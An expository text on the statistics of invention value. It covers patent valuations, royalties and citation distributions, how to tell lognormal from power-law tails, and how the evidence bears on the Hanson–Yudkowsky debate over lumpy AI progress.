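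### How errors in the answers change the tail

Owners of the German patents had to remember up to 18 years of commercial history. PatVal's organisers avoided patents that old, partly because inventors might have forgotten the details, but their respondents still had to look back five to eleven years. If memory errors are as likely to be too high as too low, they make the tail look heavier. For example, if the true σ is 2 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, a typical answer is wrong by a factor of up to 2.7. The variances add, so the measured σ is the square root of 5, or 2.24, and the top tenth's share of total value rises from 76 to 83 percent.

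Owners' optimism doesn't necessarily change the shape of the distribution. If every owner reports twice the true value, the top patents' share of the total stays the same. Owners of nearly worthless patents may exaggerate most, because they can't bring themselves to call an invention worthless, and this would make the tail look thinner. If the owners of successful patents exaggerate most, the tail looks heavier.

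Royalties provide a partial check on both problems, because a university's licensing income doesn't depend on anyone's memory or hopes. Royalties are about as concentrated as the values in the German survey, so faulty answers probably don't explain most of the skew. I give more weight to Harvard's 84 percent than to the 91.5 to 93 percent at the six universities, because in any one year some licensed patents are too new to have earned much while others are at their peak, so a single year's royalties should be more concentrated than lifetime royalties.

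Surveying only surviving patents has a larger effect than memory errors, and in the opposite direction. Removing the least valuable patents leaves the tail index of a Pareto distribution unchanged, but in a lognormal distribution it lowers the share of total value held by the most valuable tenth. If σ is 2 and only the best quarter survives, that share falls from 76 percent among all patents to 57 percent among the survivors, and someone who treated the survivors as the whole population would infer a σ of 1.46.

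The German patents are a select group. Harhoff, Narin and colleagues (1999), in *Citation Frequency and the Value of Patented Innovation*, found that full-term patents received significantly more citations than patents whose owners let them lapse. If full-term patents are the most valuable quarter of a lognormal population, an 88 percent share of their value for the top tenth requires a σ of about 3.1 in the whole population. PatVal didn't restrict its sample to full-term patents, and its σ of 2.15 would imply a top-tenth share of only 62 percent among them. The two surveys' estimates of the tail therefore differ by more than their similar top shares suggest.

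Banded answers cause most trouble at the top, because the highest band has no upper limit. For the American patents, Scherer and colleagues assumed that the average value in this band was either $200 million or $250 million, which is why the table gives a range. The higher assumption reduces the share of the bottom nine-tenths from 19 to 15 percent, a fall of about a fifth. Raising the assumed average by a quarter could hardly have that effect unless the open band held nearly all of the sample's value, so the American figure depends mostly on the average they chose. For data available only in bands, they also assumed a lognormal distribution when estimating the top-tenth share, so a σ calculated from that share partly reflects their assumption.

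Interactions between patents can hide a power law in their values. Scherer and colleagues generated three sets of 200 values from a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 0.5, then changed each value by adding or subtracting a random fraction of its neighbours' values. On logarithmic scales, the Pareto's straight line became a curve like a lognormal's, because large values greatly changed their small neighbours but were barely changed by them.

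All these figures measure private value, meaning what the owner gains, and leave out benefits to customers and imitators. If owners kept the same fraction of every invention's total benefit, the private and social distributions would have the same shape. If the fraction varies at random, private values are more spread out than social ones. If the best inventions benefit outsiders disproportionately, private values understate the tail of the social distribution. The gap between private and social value is especially large for machine-learning methods that their inventors publish for anyone to use.

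### Technical success and market size

Scherer and colleagues also used simulations to look for the source of the skew. They began with Edwin Mansfield's figures on research projects at 16 companies. On average, a project had a 57 percent chance of technical success, a successful one had a 65 percent chance of reaching the market, and a marketed one had a 74 percent chance of earning an adequate return. For each of 156 imaginary firms, Scherer and colleagues drew three probabilities from ranges around these averages, multiplied them together, and multiplied the result by a potential profit that was the same for every firm. The top tenth of firms received only 23.8 percent of the total profit.

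They then built a more detailed model in which companies race to innovate, divide the market, compete on price and lose out to newer technology. When potential profits followed a roughly uniform distribution, the top tenth of innovations accounted for 23 to 27 percent of the profits earned by the first company to market. When potential profits followed a skewed distribution modelled on American manufacturing industries, they accounted for 26 to 55 percent. None of the first 20 runs came close to the concentration found among patents.

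The model depends on chosen inputs, so it can't establish how much of the real skew comes from market size. Still, it produced realistic results only when some markets were much larger than others, and potential profit was the strongest predictor of what the first company earned. As with the share-price estimates, a forecaster who applied σ from the table to compute-equivalent gains would probably include some spread that comes from market size.

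## Using citation counts as a measure of importance

Most machine-learning methods are published in papers and free for anyone to use, so they have no renewal fees, licence income or sale price. Databases do record citations to these papers, as they do for millions of papers in every field. But a citation count measures how often later authors mention a work, so using it to estimate the work's value requires a further argument.

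### How unevenly authors cite papers

*How Popular is Your Paper* (Redner 1998) counts the citations that 783,339 papers from 1981 had received by June 1997. Of these papers, 47 percent had no citations, and 81 percent had ten or fewer. There were 2,103 papers with more than 200 citations, 282 with more than 500, and 64 with more than 1,000.

These counts give a rough tail index of 2.17, because raising the citation threshold fivefold, from 200 to 1,000, cuts the number of papers that meet it by a factor of 33, or about 5^2.17. Redner reached a similar figure by ranking papers by their citations. If the tail index is α, the citations of the kth most-cited paper fall as k^(−1/α). He measured this exponent as −0.48 for the top 12,000 papers, so α is 1/0.48, or about 2.08. He got a heavier tail when he fitted a line to the number of papers at each citation count, but he warns that few papers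 have more than about 500 citations and that the choice of range to fit is subjective.

| Source | Papers covered | Density exponent | Tail index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redner, by rank | At least 85 citations | 3.08 | 2.08 |
| Redner, direct fits | Various ranges within 50–1,000 citations | 2.6–2.8 | 1.6–1.8 |
| Newman | At least 100 citations | 3.04 | 2.04 |
| Clauset and colleagues | At least about 160 citations | 3.16 | 2.16 |

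Clauset and colleagues used the 415,229 papers published in 1981 that had at least one citation. Their power law covers only 3,455 of these papers, and a lognormal fits that range about equally well. *Power laws in citation distributions* (2014), a study of papers from 1998 to 2002, rejects the power law in about half of the fields it examines. In most of the other fields, the power law holds for less than 1 percent of papers.

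All the tail indices in the table are well above 1, whereas most of the indices for monetary value were below 1. Citations are very unequally distributed, but their tail is thinner than that of royalties or owners' valuations.

Fields also differ in how much their authors cite. In *Universality of citation distributions*, Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008) report that the average paper from 1999 had 39 citations in developmental biology and 6 in aerospace engineering. When they divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the citation distributions for 14 fields were almost the same. By this measure, an aerospace paper with 20 citations (3.5 times its field's average) ranks above a developmental biology paper with 100 (2.6 times its field's average).

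The common curve resembles a lognormal with σ² = 1.3, or σ = 1.14, which puts 44 percent of a field's citations in the top tenth of its papers. A lognormal has no tail index, but a Hill estimate from the top 1 percent of this one would be about 2.6. The pooled 1981 papers probably have a heavier tail partly because they mix fields with high and low averages. Mixing papers of different ages has a similar effect. In *Citation Networks in High Energy Physics*, which covers papers from many years, the mean is 14.6 citations and the median is 2.3. A lognormal would need a σ of 1.9 to have that ratio of mean to median.

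Across the 14 fields, σ² ranges from 1.0 to 1.8, so the top tenth's share ranges from 39 to 52 percent. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, tested the claim of a common curve on a larger scale and concluded that many fields are fairly similar, but that there are too many exceptions to call the curve universal. The only computing field in the original study was cybernetics, with 704 papers from 1999. Its σ² was 1.3, which matches the common curve, but this is very weak evidence about machine learning today.

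### How citations breed citations

Citations can be heavy-tailed even if quality is not. *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (Price, 1976) shows this with a game of chance. Each of 1,000 urns starts with one red ball and one black ball, and a player draws a ball from the first urn. If it is red, the player counts a success, puts it back with another red ball, and draws again. If it is black, the player moves on to the next urn.

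The chance of a first success is 1/2, the chance of a second after that is 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. Multiplying the first n fractions gives a 1/(n + 1) chance of at least n successes. Although all 1,000 urns started out the same, about 500 will have at least one success, 100 will have at least nine, and 10 will have at least 99. The tail index is 1, so the mean is infinite.

Papers can gain citations in a similar way without any author consciously preferring famous work. *Citation Statistics from 110 Years of Physical Review* describes an author who picks a paper at random and either cites it or cites something from its reference list. A paper with 100 citations appears in 100 reference lists, so an author who copies references is about 100 times as likely to cite it as a paper with one citation. Redner reports in *Citation Statistics From More Than a Century of Physical Review* that the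 growth of citations in the Physical Review journals between 1893 and 2003 fits this pattern.

In Price's more realistic model, new papers keep arriving, and each paper gains citations in proportion to the number it already has, counting publication as the first. The resulting distribution has a density exponent of m + 2 and a tail index of m + 1, where 1/m is the average number of citations. Part of this tail arises because older papers have had longer to accumulate citations. Among papers of the same age, citations in the model follow a geometric distribution, whose tail falls exponentially.

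Redner's data are hard to explain by luck alone, because all the papers in them came out in the same year, so none had a head start. The papers averaged 8.6 citations. If they had started equal and gained citations as in Price's model, there would be practically no chance of even one passing 500, but 282 did.

Small differences between papers could fill the gap, because proportional growth magnifies them. Suppose one paper's citations double every two years and another's every two and a half. After 16 years, the first paper's citations have grown 256-fold and the second's 84-fold, so a 25 percent difference in growth rate has produced a threefold difference in citations. If growth rates follow a bell curve, citation counts after a fixed time follow a lognormal distribution, much like the curve Radicchi and colleagues found.

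Differences in citations needn't reflect differences in quality. Miura and Sakata (2025), in *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite*, studied preprints (papers posted online without waiting for a journal) from 2015 to 2019. They estimate that preprints would have to gain citations roughly in proportion to their existing count to the power 1.3 to produce the inequality they observed, but the power they measured was below 1. Reputation did stand out. Authors whose journal articles had the most impact had an even larger lead over other authors in preprints than in journals. Prestige and quality are hard to separate, so this doesn't show that the best-known preprints are no better than the rest, but it does give a second way for citations to vary more than the quality of the ideas behind them.

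### What patent citations say about money

Some patents have both a citation count and an estimated value, so we can compare the two. *Patent Value and Citations* (Abrams, Akcigit and Grennan, 2013) reports that Trajtenberg did this in 1990 for patents on CT scanners. He inferred the patents' values from a model of the scanner market and found that value rose roughly linearly with citations. His sample was small and covered one product, but his values are closer to the benefit to society than to the owner's profit, and the benefit to society is more useful for studying published training methods.

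Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg studied whole companies and found, according to Abrams and colleagues, that the number of patents a company held did not help explain its market value after accounting for research spending, but the number weighted by citations did. Most of the market-value premium came from the very highly cited patents. This is encouraging for using citations to find important work, but the relationship can be much stronger between companies than between individual patents. Kogan and colleagues found only a tiny link between citations and value among patents from the same company and year.

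Abrams and colleagues had data on licensing income from tens of thousands of patents, mostly in technology, held by companies that license patents but make no products. The revenues were rescaled for confidentiality, which leaves the ratios between patents unchanged. Mean revenue per patent was $235,723, and the median was $47,955.

Citations rose with revenue among the less lucrative patents and fell among the more lucrative ones, so the graph is an inverted U. Abrams and colleagues think citations fall because owners protect a profitable invention by surrounding it with further patents, which deters rivals from producing follow-up inventions that would cite the original. In support of this, patents with follow-on applications from the same owner were especially common where revenue was high and citations were low. In an extension of their model, the benefit to society still rises with citations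 throughout.

I would not put much weight on where the curve peaks. The peak is at about $152,000 when Abrams and colleagues leave out the top 5 percent of patents by revenue, and at about $1.6 million when they leave out only the top 1 percent. Revenue explains just 6 percent of the variation in citations in either case. The downward slope is statistically significant between the 75th and 95th percentiles of revenue, but revenue explains almost none of the variation in citations in that range.

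The graph leaves out the top 5 percent of patents, which earned at least two-fifths of the revenue. Half of all patents earned no more than $47,955 each, and the next 45 percent earned no more than about $250,000 each, the value at which the graph ends. Together, those 95 percent earned at most about 58 percent of the revenue.

Revenue is much more unequal than citations for the same patents. The standard deviation of revenue is 8.9 times its mean, compared with 2.0 times for lifetime citations. Using citation counts directly as a measure of patent value would therefore greatly underestimate how heavy the tail is.

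The fencing explanation applies poorly to a machine-learning method that its inventors have published openly. The same problem is more extreme when a laboratory keeps its best method secret, because there is no paper to cite.

### The Hanson and Yudkowsky dispute

In 2018 the economist Robin Hanson proposed using citations to settle an argument about whether one team will pull far ahead in AI. He expected powerful AI to develop across the world, with many systems at similar levels. The main reason he saw to expect otherwise was that AI progress might be unusually "lumpy", arriving in fewer and larger pieces than progress in other fields. A team that found a very large piece could jump past the others.

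Hanson thought this unlikely because research on innovation, as he read it, shows that most of the value usually lies in many small innovations, with exceptions such as nuclear weapons. He also argued that larger advances attract more citations, so citations should be more unequal in a field with lumpier progress. But Radicchi and colleagues found that the citation curve is nearly the same in most fields. If machine learning were much lumpier than other research, its citations should depart from that curve, even if it had become lumpier only in the previous five years. Hanson expected to find no large departure.

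The proposal came out of Hanson's long disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. Yudkowsky had pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without using records of human games. It discarded everything people had learned about Go, yet it improved very fast and played better than its predecessors. Yudkowsky thought this fit his picture of AI progress much better than Hanson's. Hanson replied that one large earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's view of how large earthquakes usually are, though two large AI gains in a row would be stronger evidence. Yudkowsky asked what could change Hanson's mind before it was too late to matter, and one answer was unusually unequal citations.

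Hanson's reply about earthquakes works if we already know the distribution well, as seismologists do from thousands of earthquakes. For AI advances, the tail index α is uncertain, so a single case can be quite informative. Among 100 draws from a Pareto distribution, the chance that at least one is at least 100 times the minimum is about 10 percent if α is 1.5 and 0.01 percent if α is 3. A forecaster who had thought both values equally likely should move almost entirely to 1.5 after seeing such a draw. But neither side measured the size of the AlphaGo Zero advance on a scale that also covers ordinary advances, so it's unclear whether it was that large.

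### Is most of the value in small innovations?

The returns data go against Hanson's premise, at least if "small" means small compared with other innovations. The top tenth of each of the eight sets that Scherer and colleagues studied held about half of the set's value or more.

The premise is easier to defend if "small" means small compared with the total. In a sample of 10,000 inventions from a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, the top 1,000 hold 46 percent of the total value, but the largest one typically holds only a few percent. A team that made one of those 1,000 inventions would not account for most of the field's progress. This defence weakens as α falls, and most of the tail indices for returns were below 1. In that range, the largest case can hold a substantial share of the total however many cases there are.

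Some of the inequality in returns comes from differences in market size, which have little to do with the size of a technical step. So the returns refute the claim that most private value comes from many small innovations, but they don't show whether most technical progress comes from them.

Hanson later added that patent values by subject would be more direct evidence than citations, and a few such figures exist. In Bessen's renewal estimates, as Abrams and colleagues report them, the mean value is 5.7 times the median for electrical and electronic patents but only 2.1 times for computers and communications. This suggests that values are less unequal in computing, which supports Hanson's view. But we can learn almost nothing about the most valuable patents from renewal fees, and Bessen's patents long predate modern machine learning.

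*Lumpiness*, a personal wiki page, raises a different objection, that progress in an ordinary field might already be uneven enough for one discovery to put a team far ahead. If so, finding an ordinary citation curve in machine learning wouldn't rule out a sudden lead. The page also describes a case in which many small insights have little effect until the last one makes the whole system work, so performance jumps even though no single insight was large.

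### Citation inequality in machine learning

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) come closest to the measurement Hanson wanted, in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*. They analysed 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025 and calculated a Gini coefficient for each year's citations. This is 0 when every paper gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a single paper gets them all. The coefficient stayed at about 0.60 until 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, when it began to climb. It peaked at 0.69 and has since fallen slightly.

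For a lognormal, the Gini coefficient is

2Φ(σ/√2) − 1,

so an increase from 0.60 to 0.69 corresponds to an increase in σ from 1.19 to 1.44, and in the top tenth's share from 46 to 56 percent. By the same formula, the 14 fields that Radicchi and colleagues studied run from 0.52 to 0.66. Taken at face value, computer science has gone from the middle of that range to just above it, which is the kind of departure Hanson said he didn't expect.

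The increase in citation inequality may not reflect a change in the size of AI advances, for several reasons. Lu and colleagues measured all of computer science, and AI's share of its papers grew from 40 to more than 55 percent between 2017 and 2025. If AI papers get more citations on average than other papers, this shift can change the overall inequality even when nothing changes within AI. Lu and colleagues also counted the citations made in a given year, whereas Radicchi and colleagues compared papers of the same age. They give no citation figures for other fields over the same period, so the increase could be part of a general trend. Lu and colleagues attribute the increase to researchers crowding into one line of work, which can make citations more unequal without any change in the size of advances.

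How a study treats uncited papers can affect the Gini coefficient more than any of this. If 47 percent of papers have no citations, as in Redner's data, and the rest follow a lognormal with σ = 1.14, the Gini coefficient is 0.58 without the uncited papers and 0.78 with them. Coefficients are therefore not comparable between studies that treat uncited papers differently. The 0.69 for computer science can't be compared with the 0.88 that Miura and Sakata found across all their preprints, or with the 0.65 that *LAND* (2026) gives for new citations in 2025 to data sets for neuromorphic computing (hardware that imitates the nervous system).

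Miura and Sakata compare fields indirectly. They matched each category of preprints with journals of similar subject, age and average citations, and found that citations were more unequal among the preprints in every category. This held for computer science even without extreme cases such as the transformer paper. But the gap was largest in condensed-matter physics, followed by astrophysics, so computer science doesn't stand out on this measure. Because the papers date from 2015 to 2019, the comparison misses most of the period in which Lu and colleagues found the increase.

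A proper test would take machine-learning papers from a single year, count their citations after a fixed time, divide by the average, and compare the resulting σ with that of other fields measured the same way. Even a similar σ might mean little because, as Hanson himself pointed out, citations may depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. Suppose the best of 1,000 methods in one field saves 3 percent of the computing cost, and the best of 1,000 in another saves 90 percent. If researchers in both fields cite the best available method, the two fields could have identical citation curves. Hanson thought this would be surprising and wanted clear evidence before accepting it. Cumulative advantage makes it less surprising, because a method only slightly better than its rivals can still receive most of the citations.

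## Deciding between a lognormal and a power-law tail

Royalties, owners' valuations and citation counts all have long upper tails, and a forecaster extrapolating one of them has to choose a curve. Suppose a lognormal with σ = 2.5 and a power law with a tail index of 0.84 both fit the most valuable tenth of a set of inventions. Under either curve, about 14 percent of these inventions are worth more than ten times the minimum value in that group. The share worth more than 100 times the minimum is 0.9 percent under the lognormal and 2.1 percent under the power law. Above 1,000 times, the shares are 0.026 and 0.30 percent, so such inventions are more than eleven times as common under the power law. Most samples contain few or no inventions in the range where the curves differ, even when they contain plenty in the range where the curves agree.

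### Fitting a power law and testing it

Analysts usually start with a plot. Clauset and colleagues recommend the four steps that follow it.

1. For each value in the data, calculate the share of cases that exceed it, and plot these shares against the values on logarithmic axes. A power law gives a straight line with a slope of −α.
2. Choose the threshold m. Try each value in the data in turn, estimate α from the cases above it, and find D, the largest gap between the cumulative shares in the sample and those under the fitted curve. Keep the threshold with the smallest D.
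3. Estimate α from the k cases above that threshold with the Hill formula, α = k / Σ ln(x/m). The standard error is about α/√k.
4. Test whether a power law is plausible at all, by checking whether D is larger than chance would produce.
5. Compare the power law with a lognormal by a likelihood ratio.

The Hill formula is the maximum-likelihood estimate of α. For k values from a Pareto distribution, the log-likelihood is k ln α − α Σ ln(x/m), plus terms that don't contain α. It peaks where its slope, k/α − Σ ln(x/m), is zero, and solving for α gives the formula.

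We can calculate D for the four patents worth $1.2, $1.5, $2 and $6 million, which gave a Hill estimate of 1.3. The fitted curve puts 21 percent of patents between $1 million and $1.2 million, where the sample has none. This is the largest gap between the curve and the sample, so D is 0.21.

Setting the threshold too low biases α by including cases that don't follow the power law, while setting it too high discards usable data. Clauset and colleagues simulated samples with a known threshold and found that the error in α grew quickly as they moved the threshold below its true value and slowly as they moved it above. In another set of simulations, they needed about 1,000 cases above the threshold to locate it well. They suggest at least 50 cases for a reliable α once the threshold is known. Some analysts instead plot the Hill estimate against the threshold (a Hill plot) and judge by eye where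 it levels off. Others use the top tenth of the data, regardless of where the power law begins.

In the fourth step, the analyst generates many artificial data sets that follow the fitted power law above the threshold and resemble the real data below it. The analyst then fits a new power law to each and calculates its D. The p-value is the fraction of artificial data sets with a larger D than the real data. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law when p is 0.1 or less, and they recommend about 2,500 artificial sets for a p-value accurate to two decimal places. A high p-value doesn't establish a power law, because lognormal and exponential data also passed in their tests on samples of 100 or fewer.

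The fifth step checks whether another curve fits just as well. For each case above the threshold, the analyst divides its probability density under the power law by its density under the lognormal and takes the logarithm, then adds up the logarithms. If the total is positive, the power law fits better, and if it is negative, the lognormal does. To see whether the sign could be due to chance, the analyst divides the total by √k times the standard deviation of the individual logarithms, where k is the number of cases above the threshold. If the result is within about 1.6 of zero, neither curve fits significantly better.

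The Hill formula assumes continuous values, so it needs an adjustment for citation counts, which are whole numbers. On simulated whole numbers with a true tail index of 1.5 and a minimum of 1, Clauset and colleagues got an estimate of 3.46 from the unadjusted formula. Replacing the threshold m with m − ½ makes the estimate accurate to about 1 percent once m is at least 6. Without the adjustment, m has to be about 100 for the same accuracy. At a threshold of 20 citations, the unadjusted formula would give about 3.8 for a true tail index of 3.5.

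### Why a straight line is weak evidence

Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal with σ = 2 and an exponential distribution. All three samples looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes, so someone judging by eye could have taken any of them for a power law.

On a log-log plot of the share of inventions above each value, a lognormal bends, but slowly. At σ = 2.5, the slope steepens from −0.70 at the 90th percentile to −1.07 at the 99th, while the value rises about 14-fold. In a sample of 200 inventions, only about 20 points would lie above the 90th percentile, and the highest few would be widely scattered.

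Fitting the line by regression doesn't solve the problem, because a straight line can account for most of the variation in data that don't follow a power law. The slope can also be badly wrong. Clauset and colleagues simulated 10,000 continuous values with a tail index of 1.5, and regressions on histograms of these values gave estimates of 0.39 and 0.19. A regression on the ranked values gave a close estimate, 1.487, but its stated standard error was 0.0003, much smaller than the actual error of 0.013. The Hill estimate was 1.50, with a standard error of 0.02.

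Scherer and colleagues estimated the tail indices of their eight sets of returns by fitting straight lines, so the indices are less certain than the regression output implies. Even a Hill estimate would have a standard error of about 0.10 for the 81 German patents in the tail, and about 0.13 for the top quarter of the 118 Harvard patents. The German index is 0.87, only a little more than one standard error below 1.

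Clauset and colleagues applied their procedure to 24 data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws, including city populations, wars and book sales. They rejected the power law for seven. Of the other 17, only the word frequencies in *Moby Dick* convincingly followed a power law with no plausible alternative. The likelihood ratio ruled out the lognormal for only one of the 24, the sizes of downloaded files, and the power law also fitted that one badly.

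Tests often fail to rule out the lognormal partly because they use only the cases above the threshold. With a large enough σ and a low enough median, a lognormal is almost straight there on a log-log plot, like a power law, even if it fits the rest of the data badly. A forecaster who wants one lognormal for all inventions should therefore check that the curve that fits the tail also fits the cases below the threshold.

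### The dispute over patent values

Harhoff and colleagues compared three curves for the values of full-term German patents, using graphs and maximum likelihood. Sanditov (2005), in *Patent Citations, the Value of Innovations and Technological Trajectories*, reports that they defined the tail as patents worth more than DM 23,000. The Pareto distribution they tried had one parameter, the lognormal two and the Singh-Maddala three. Under a Singh-Maddala distribution, the share of cases above x is

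[1 + (x/b)^a]^(−q).

When x is much larger than b, this falls as x to the power −aq, so the curve has a power-law tail with index aq. The curve can bend at lower values of x.

The lognormal fitted best. It isn't surprising that it fitted better than the Pareto, which has to be a straight line on a log-log plot all the way down to DM 23,000. The comparison with the Singh-Maddala is more informative, because that curve combines a flexible lower part with a power-law tail and has an extra parameter. But maximum likelihood fits a curve to all the patents, and the great majority were worth far less than the best ones, so the curve that fits best overall can still have the wrong shape for the top ten.

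According to *Apportioning value in patent portfolio license and sale agreements*, Schankerman (1998) used renewal records for nearly all patents applied for in France between 1969 and 1982. In pharmaceuticals, chemicals, mechanical engineering and electronics, the lognormal fitted better than the other distributions he tried. The agreement among the four fields supports the lognormal for the middle of the distribution. The same weakness keeps it from confirming the upper tail, because renewal records don't distinguish among patents whose owners paid every fee.

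Silverberg and Verspagen used extreme-value statistics, a set of methods for studying the largest values in a sample. Their data covered citations to patents at the European and US patent offices, citations to Trajtenberg's CT-scanner patents, Harvard's licence revenues, and owners' valuations of patents in the Netherlands and the UK. They found that the distributions as a whole resemble a lognormal but argued that the tails are fat. Their 2004 working paper gives a tail index of around 0.7 for returns and 3 to 5 for citations. Their 2007 article gives about 0.6 to 1 for returns and the same range for citations. The indices for patent citations were roughly constant over time and significantly lower for US patents than for European ones.

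They used a maximum-likelihood method for grouped data on the Dutch and British valuations, trying several definitions of the tail, and the Hill estimator with thresholds chosen from the data for everything else. Grouped data record only the band that each value falls in, but this is enough to estimate α. Suppose 30 patents are worth more than €1 million and six of those are worth more than €10 million. Under a power law, the expected fraction above €10 million is 10^(−α). The observed fraction is 6/30, or 0.2, so the estimate of α is 0.70. With so few patents, its standard error is 0.16.

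Sanditov reports that Silverberg and Verspagen found that a Pareto fitted the tail better than a lognormal once they had set the tail's lower bound correctly. So the two groups agree about most patents but disagree about the most valuable ones, partly because they started the tail at different points.

Sample size matters here. The Harvard data that Scherer and colleagues used contain only 118 patents, and Silverberg and Verspagen describe their own Harvard data set as small. Citation data are far more plentiful. Sanditov studied 50,263 patents that American inventors applied for in 1989, a cohort similar to one of Silverberg and Verspagen's, and 61,799 European patents from the same year. His Hill plots levelled off between 3 and 4 for both.

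Silverberg and Verspagen tested for heavy tails, which a lognormal also has. Finding a heavy tail is therefore evidence only against an exponential. Evidence against a lognormal has to come from the shape of the tail or from the low tail index for returns.

### How a lognormal gives a tail index below 1

A low index doesn't rule out a lognormal. The top tenth of a bell curve starts 1.28 standard deviations above the centre, and its members are on average 1.755 standard deviations above the centre, which is 0.473 above the starting point. For a lognormal, one standard deviation of the logarithm is σ, so the average log excess is 0.473σ. The Hill estimate is the reciprocal of that, or

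2.11/σ.

At σ = 2.5, this is 0.84. An analyst who mistook it for a true tail index would conclude that the mean is infinite, but the mean of this lognormal is about 23 times its median.

The same calculation at other thresholds gives the following estimates for very large samples:

| Cases used | Hill estimate | If σ = 1.5 | If σ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 1.25/σ | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Top quarter | 1.68/σ | 1.12 | 0.67 |
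| Top tenth | 2.11/σ | 1.41 | 0.84 |
| Top 1% | 2.95/σ | 1.97 | 1.18 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.61/σ | 2.41 | 1.44 |

A true power law would give the same estimate in every row. For a lognormal, the estimate rises with the threshold, and at σ = 2.5 it passes 1 between the top tenth and the top 1 percent. The reported index therefore depends on the threshold as well as on the inventions. An estimate of 0.84 could come from the top half of a lognormal with σ = 1.5 or from the top tenth of one with σ = 2.5.

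With the threshold at the 90th percentile, lognormals with σ between 2.1 and 3.5 give Hill estimates from 0.6 to 1, the whole range that Silverberg and Verspagen found for returns. With the threshold at the 75th percentile, σ only needs to be between 1.7 and 2.8. For example, the top-tenth share of Harvard's royalties is 84 percent, which implies a σ of 2.28. A lognormal with that σ should give a Hill estimate of 0.74 for the top quarter, and Scherer and colleagues measured 0.71. This match is about as close as the one for the German patents, but the American-owned patents remain an exception.

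The threshold may also explain part of the difference between returns and citations. An analyst with 118 patents has to use about the top quarter to have enough cases, while one with 50,000 can use the top 1 percent or less. For the same lognormal, moving from the top quarter to the top 0.1 percent raises the Hill estimate by a factor of 2.2. The indices for citations are at least three times those for returns, so thresholds can't explain the whole difference. Abrams and colleagues also found that revenue was much more unequal than citations for the same patents, and that comparison doesn't depend on a threshold.

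### How many cases would separate the two shapes

One way to tell a lognormal from a power law is to check whether the Hill estimate of the tail index rises with the threshold, as it does for a lognormal. In a sample of 772 patents, the size of the German survey, the top tenth contains 77 patents and the top 1 percent contains eight. If the values came from a lognormal with σ = 2.5, the Hill estimates would be about 0.84 ± 0.10 for the top tenth and 1.18 ± 0.42 for the top 1 percent. This rise is smaller than the second standard error, so a power law with an index of 0.84 could easily produce the same two estimates. With 50,000 patents, the estimate for the top 1 percent would be 1.18 ± 0.05, and the rise would be obvious.

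The likelihood ratio makes fuller use of the data. Suppose the values are lognormal and the analyst uses the top tenth. The lognormal's log-likelihood then exceeds that of the best-fitting power law by an average of 0.0113 per case, with a standard deviation of 0.134 across cases. With k cases in the tail, the test statistic is therefore about √k × 0.0113/0.134, or 0.085√k. It reaches 1.645 (p = 0.1) when k is about 380.

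| Cases used | Needed above the threshold | Needed in the whole sample |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 190 | 740 |
| Top tenth | 380 | 3,800 |
| Top 1% | 1,100 | 110,000 |

These samples give an even chance of a significant result. For an 80 percent chance with the top tenth, the sample would need about 8,600 cases. The requirement doesn't depend on σ, because changing σ rescales the logarithms without altering the shape of their distribution. The calculation leaves out the uncertainty from estimating the lognormal's parameters.

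By this standard, the German survey was just large enough to detect the bend in its top quarter (193 patents), but much too small to detect it in the top tenth. Harvard's 118 patents were too few at either threshold. The better fit of a lognormal to the German data is therefore reasonable evidence about the shape of the top quarter as a whole, but neither dataset had enough valuations or royalties to establish the shape of the top few percent.

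Simulations by Clauset and colleagues support this caution. When they classified samples by the sign of the likelihood ratio alone, they often mistook one distribution for the other at moderate sample sizes. When they also required a significant result, wrong answers fell to a few per thousand, because they left the doubtful samples undecided.

Silverberg and Verspagen allow most of the distribution to be lognormal, which makes their claim harder to test than if the choice were between a pure lognormal and a pure power law. Under a lognormal with a power-law tail, the Hill estimate would rise with the threshold at first and then level off. Under a pure lognormal, it would keep rising, but ever more slowly. With σ = 0.9, for example, a pure lognormal gives an estimate of 3.3 in the top 1 percent and 4.0 in the top 0.1 percent. In a cohort of 50,000 patents, the top 0.1 percent would be only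 50 patents, and the estimate from them would have a standard error of about 0.6. On a Hill plot, the slow rise from 3.3 to 4.0 would look much like Sanditov's level stretch between 3 and 4.

### Looking at how the tail arises

When the tests are inconclusive, Clauset and colleagues advise asking whether some mechanism favours one distribution. For the value of an invention, the obvious mechanism is that many independent factors multiply together, which leads to a lognormal. The product could still have a power-law tail if one of the factors had one. For example, if market sizes follow a power law and the other factors vary less, the most valuable inventions will mostly be those with the largest markets, and their values will follow the same power law.

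For citations, the candidate explanation is feedback, in which patents that already have citations attract more. Sanditov modelled a fixed cohort of patents that all start with nearly the same chance of being cited. When a patent's chance rose in direct proportion to its citations, the tail was thinner than in the 1989 data. Proportional feedback eventually gives an exponential tail in a closed cohort, but not in Price's model, where new papers keep arriving. The fit was much better when the chance depended on the number of citations raised to the power 1.26 for American patents and 1.3 for European ones. The American fit was good up to about 150 citations, which covers 99.98 percent of the patents.

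This model produces a fat tail at the sample sizes he studied, but if the process ran forever, one patent would get nearly all the citations. A tail that resembles a power law over ten years of citations can therefore come from a process whose long-run distribution isn't a power law, which is another reason not to extrapolate the fitted line far beyond the data.

Sanditov repeated the fit for American data-processing patents alone. These patents received more citations than others, but their best-fitting exponent was also 1.26, so computing doesn't appear to have an unusual citation tail in this cohort.

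## What to do when the estimated mean is infinite

Owners' valuations, royalties and start-up returns mostly gave tail indices below 1, although a lognormal distribution could have produced many of them. A forecaster who takes such an index at face value gets an infinite mean for the value of the next invention. The same problem arises in other fields. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) lists tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from nuclear accidents and cyber incidents.

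### Why the mean diverges

To calculate a mean, we multiply each possible value by its probability and add up the results. Suppose values follow a Pareto distribution with exponent α and a minimum of $100,000, and we divide them into tenfold ranges: $100,000 to $1 million, $1 million to $10 million, and so on. Each range is 10^α times less likely than the one before, but its values are ten times as large, so it adds 10^(1 − α) times as much to the mean.

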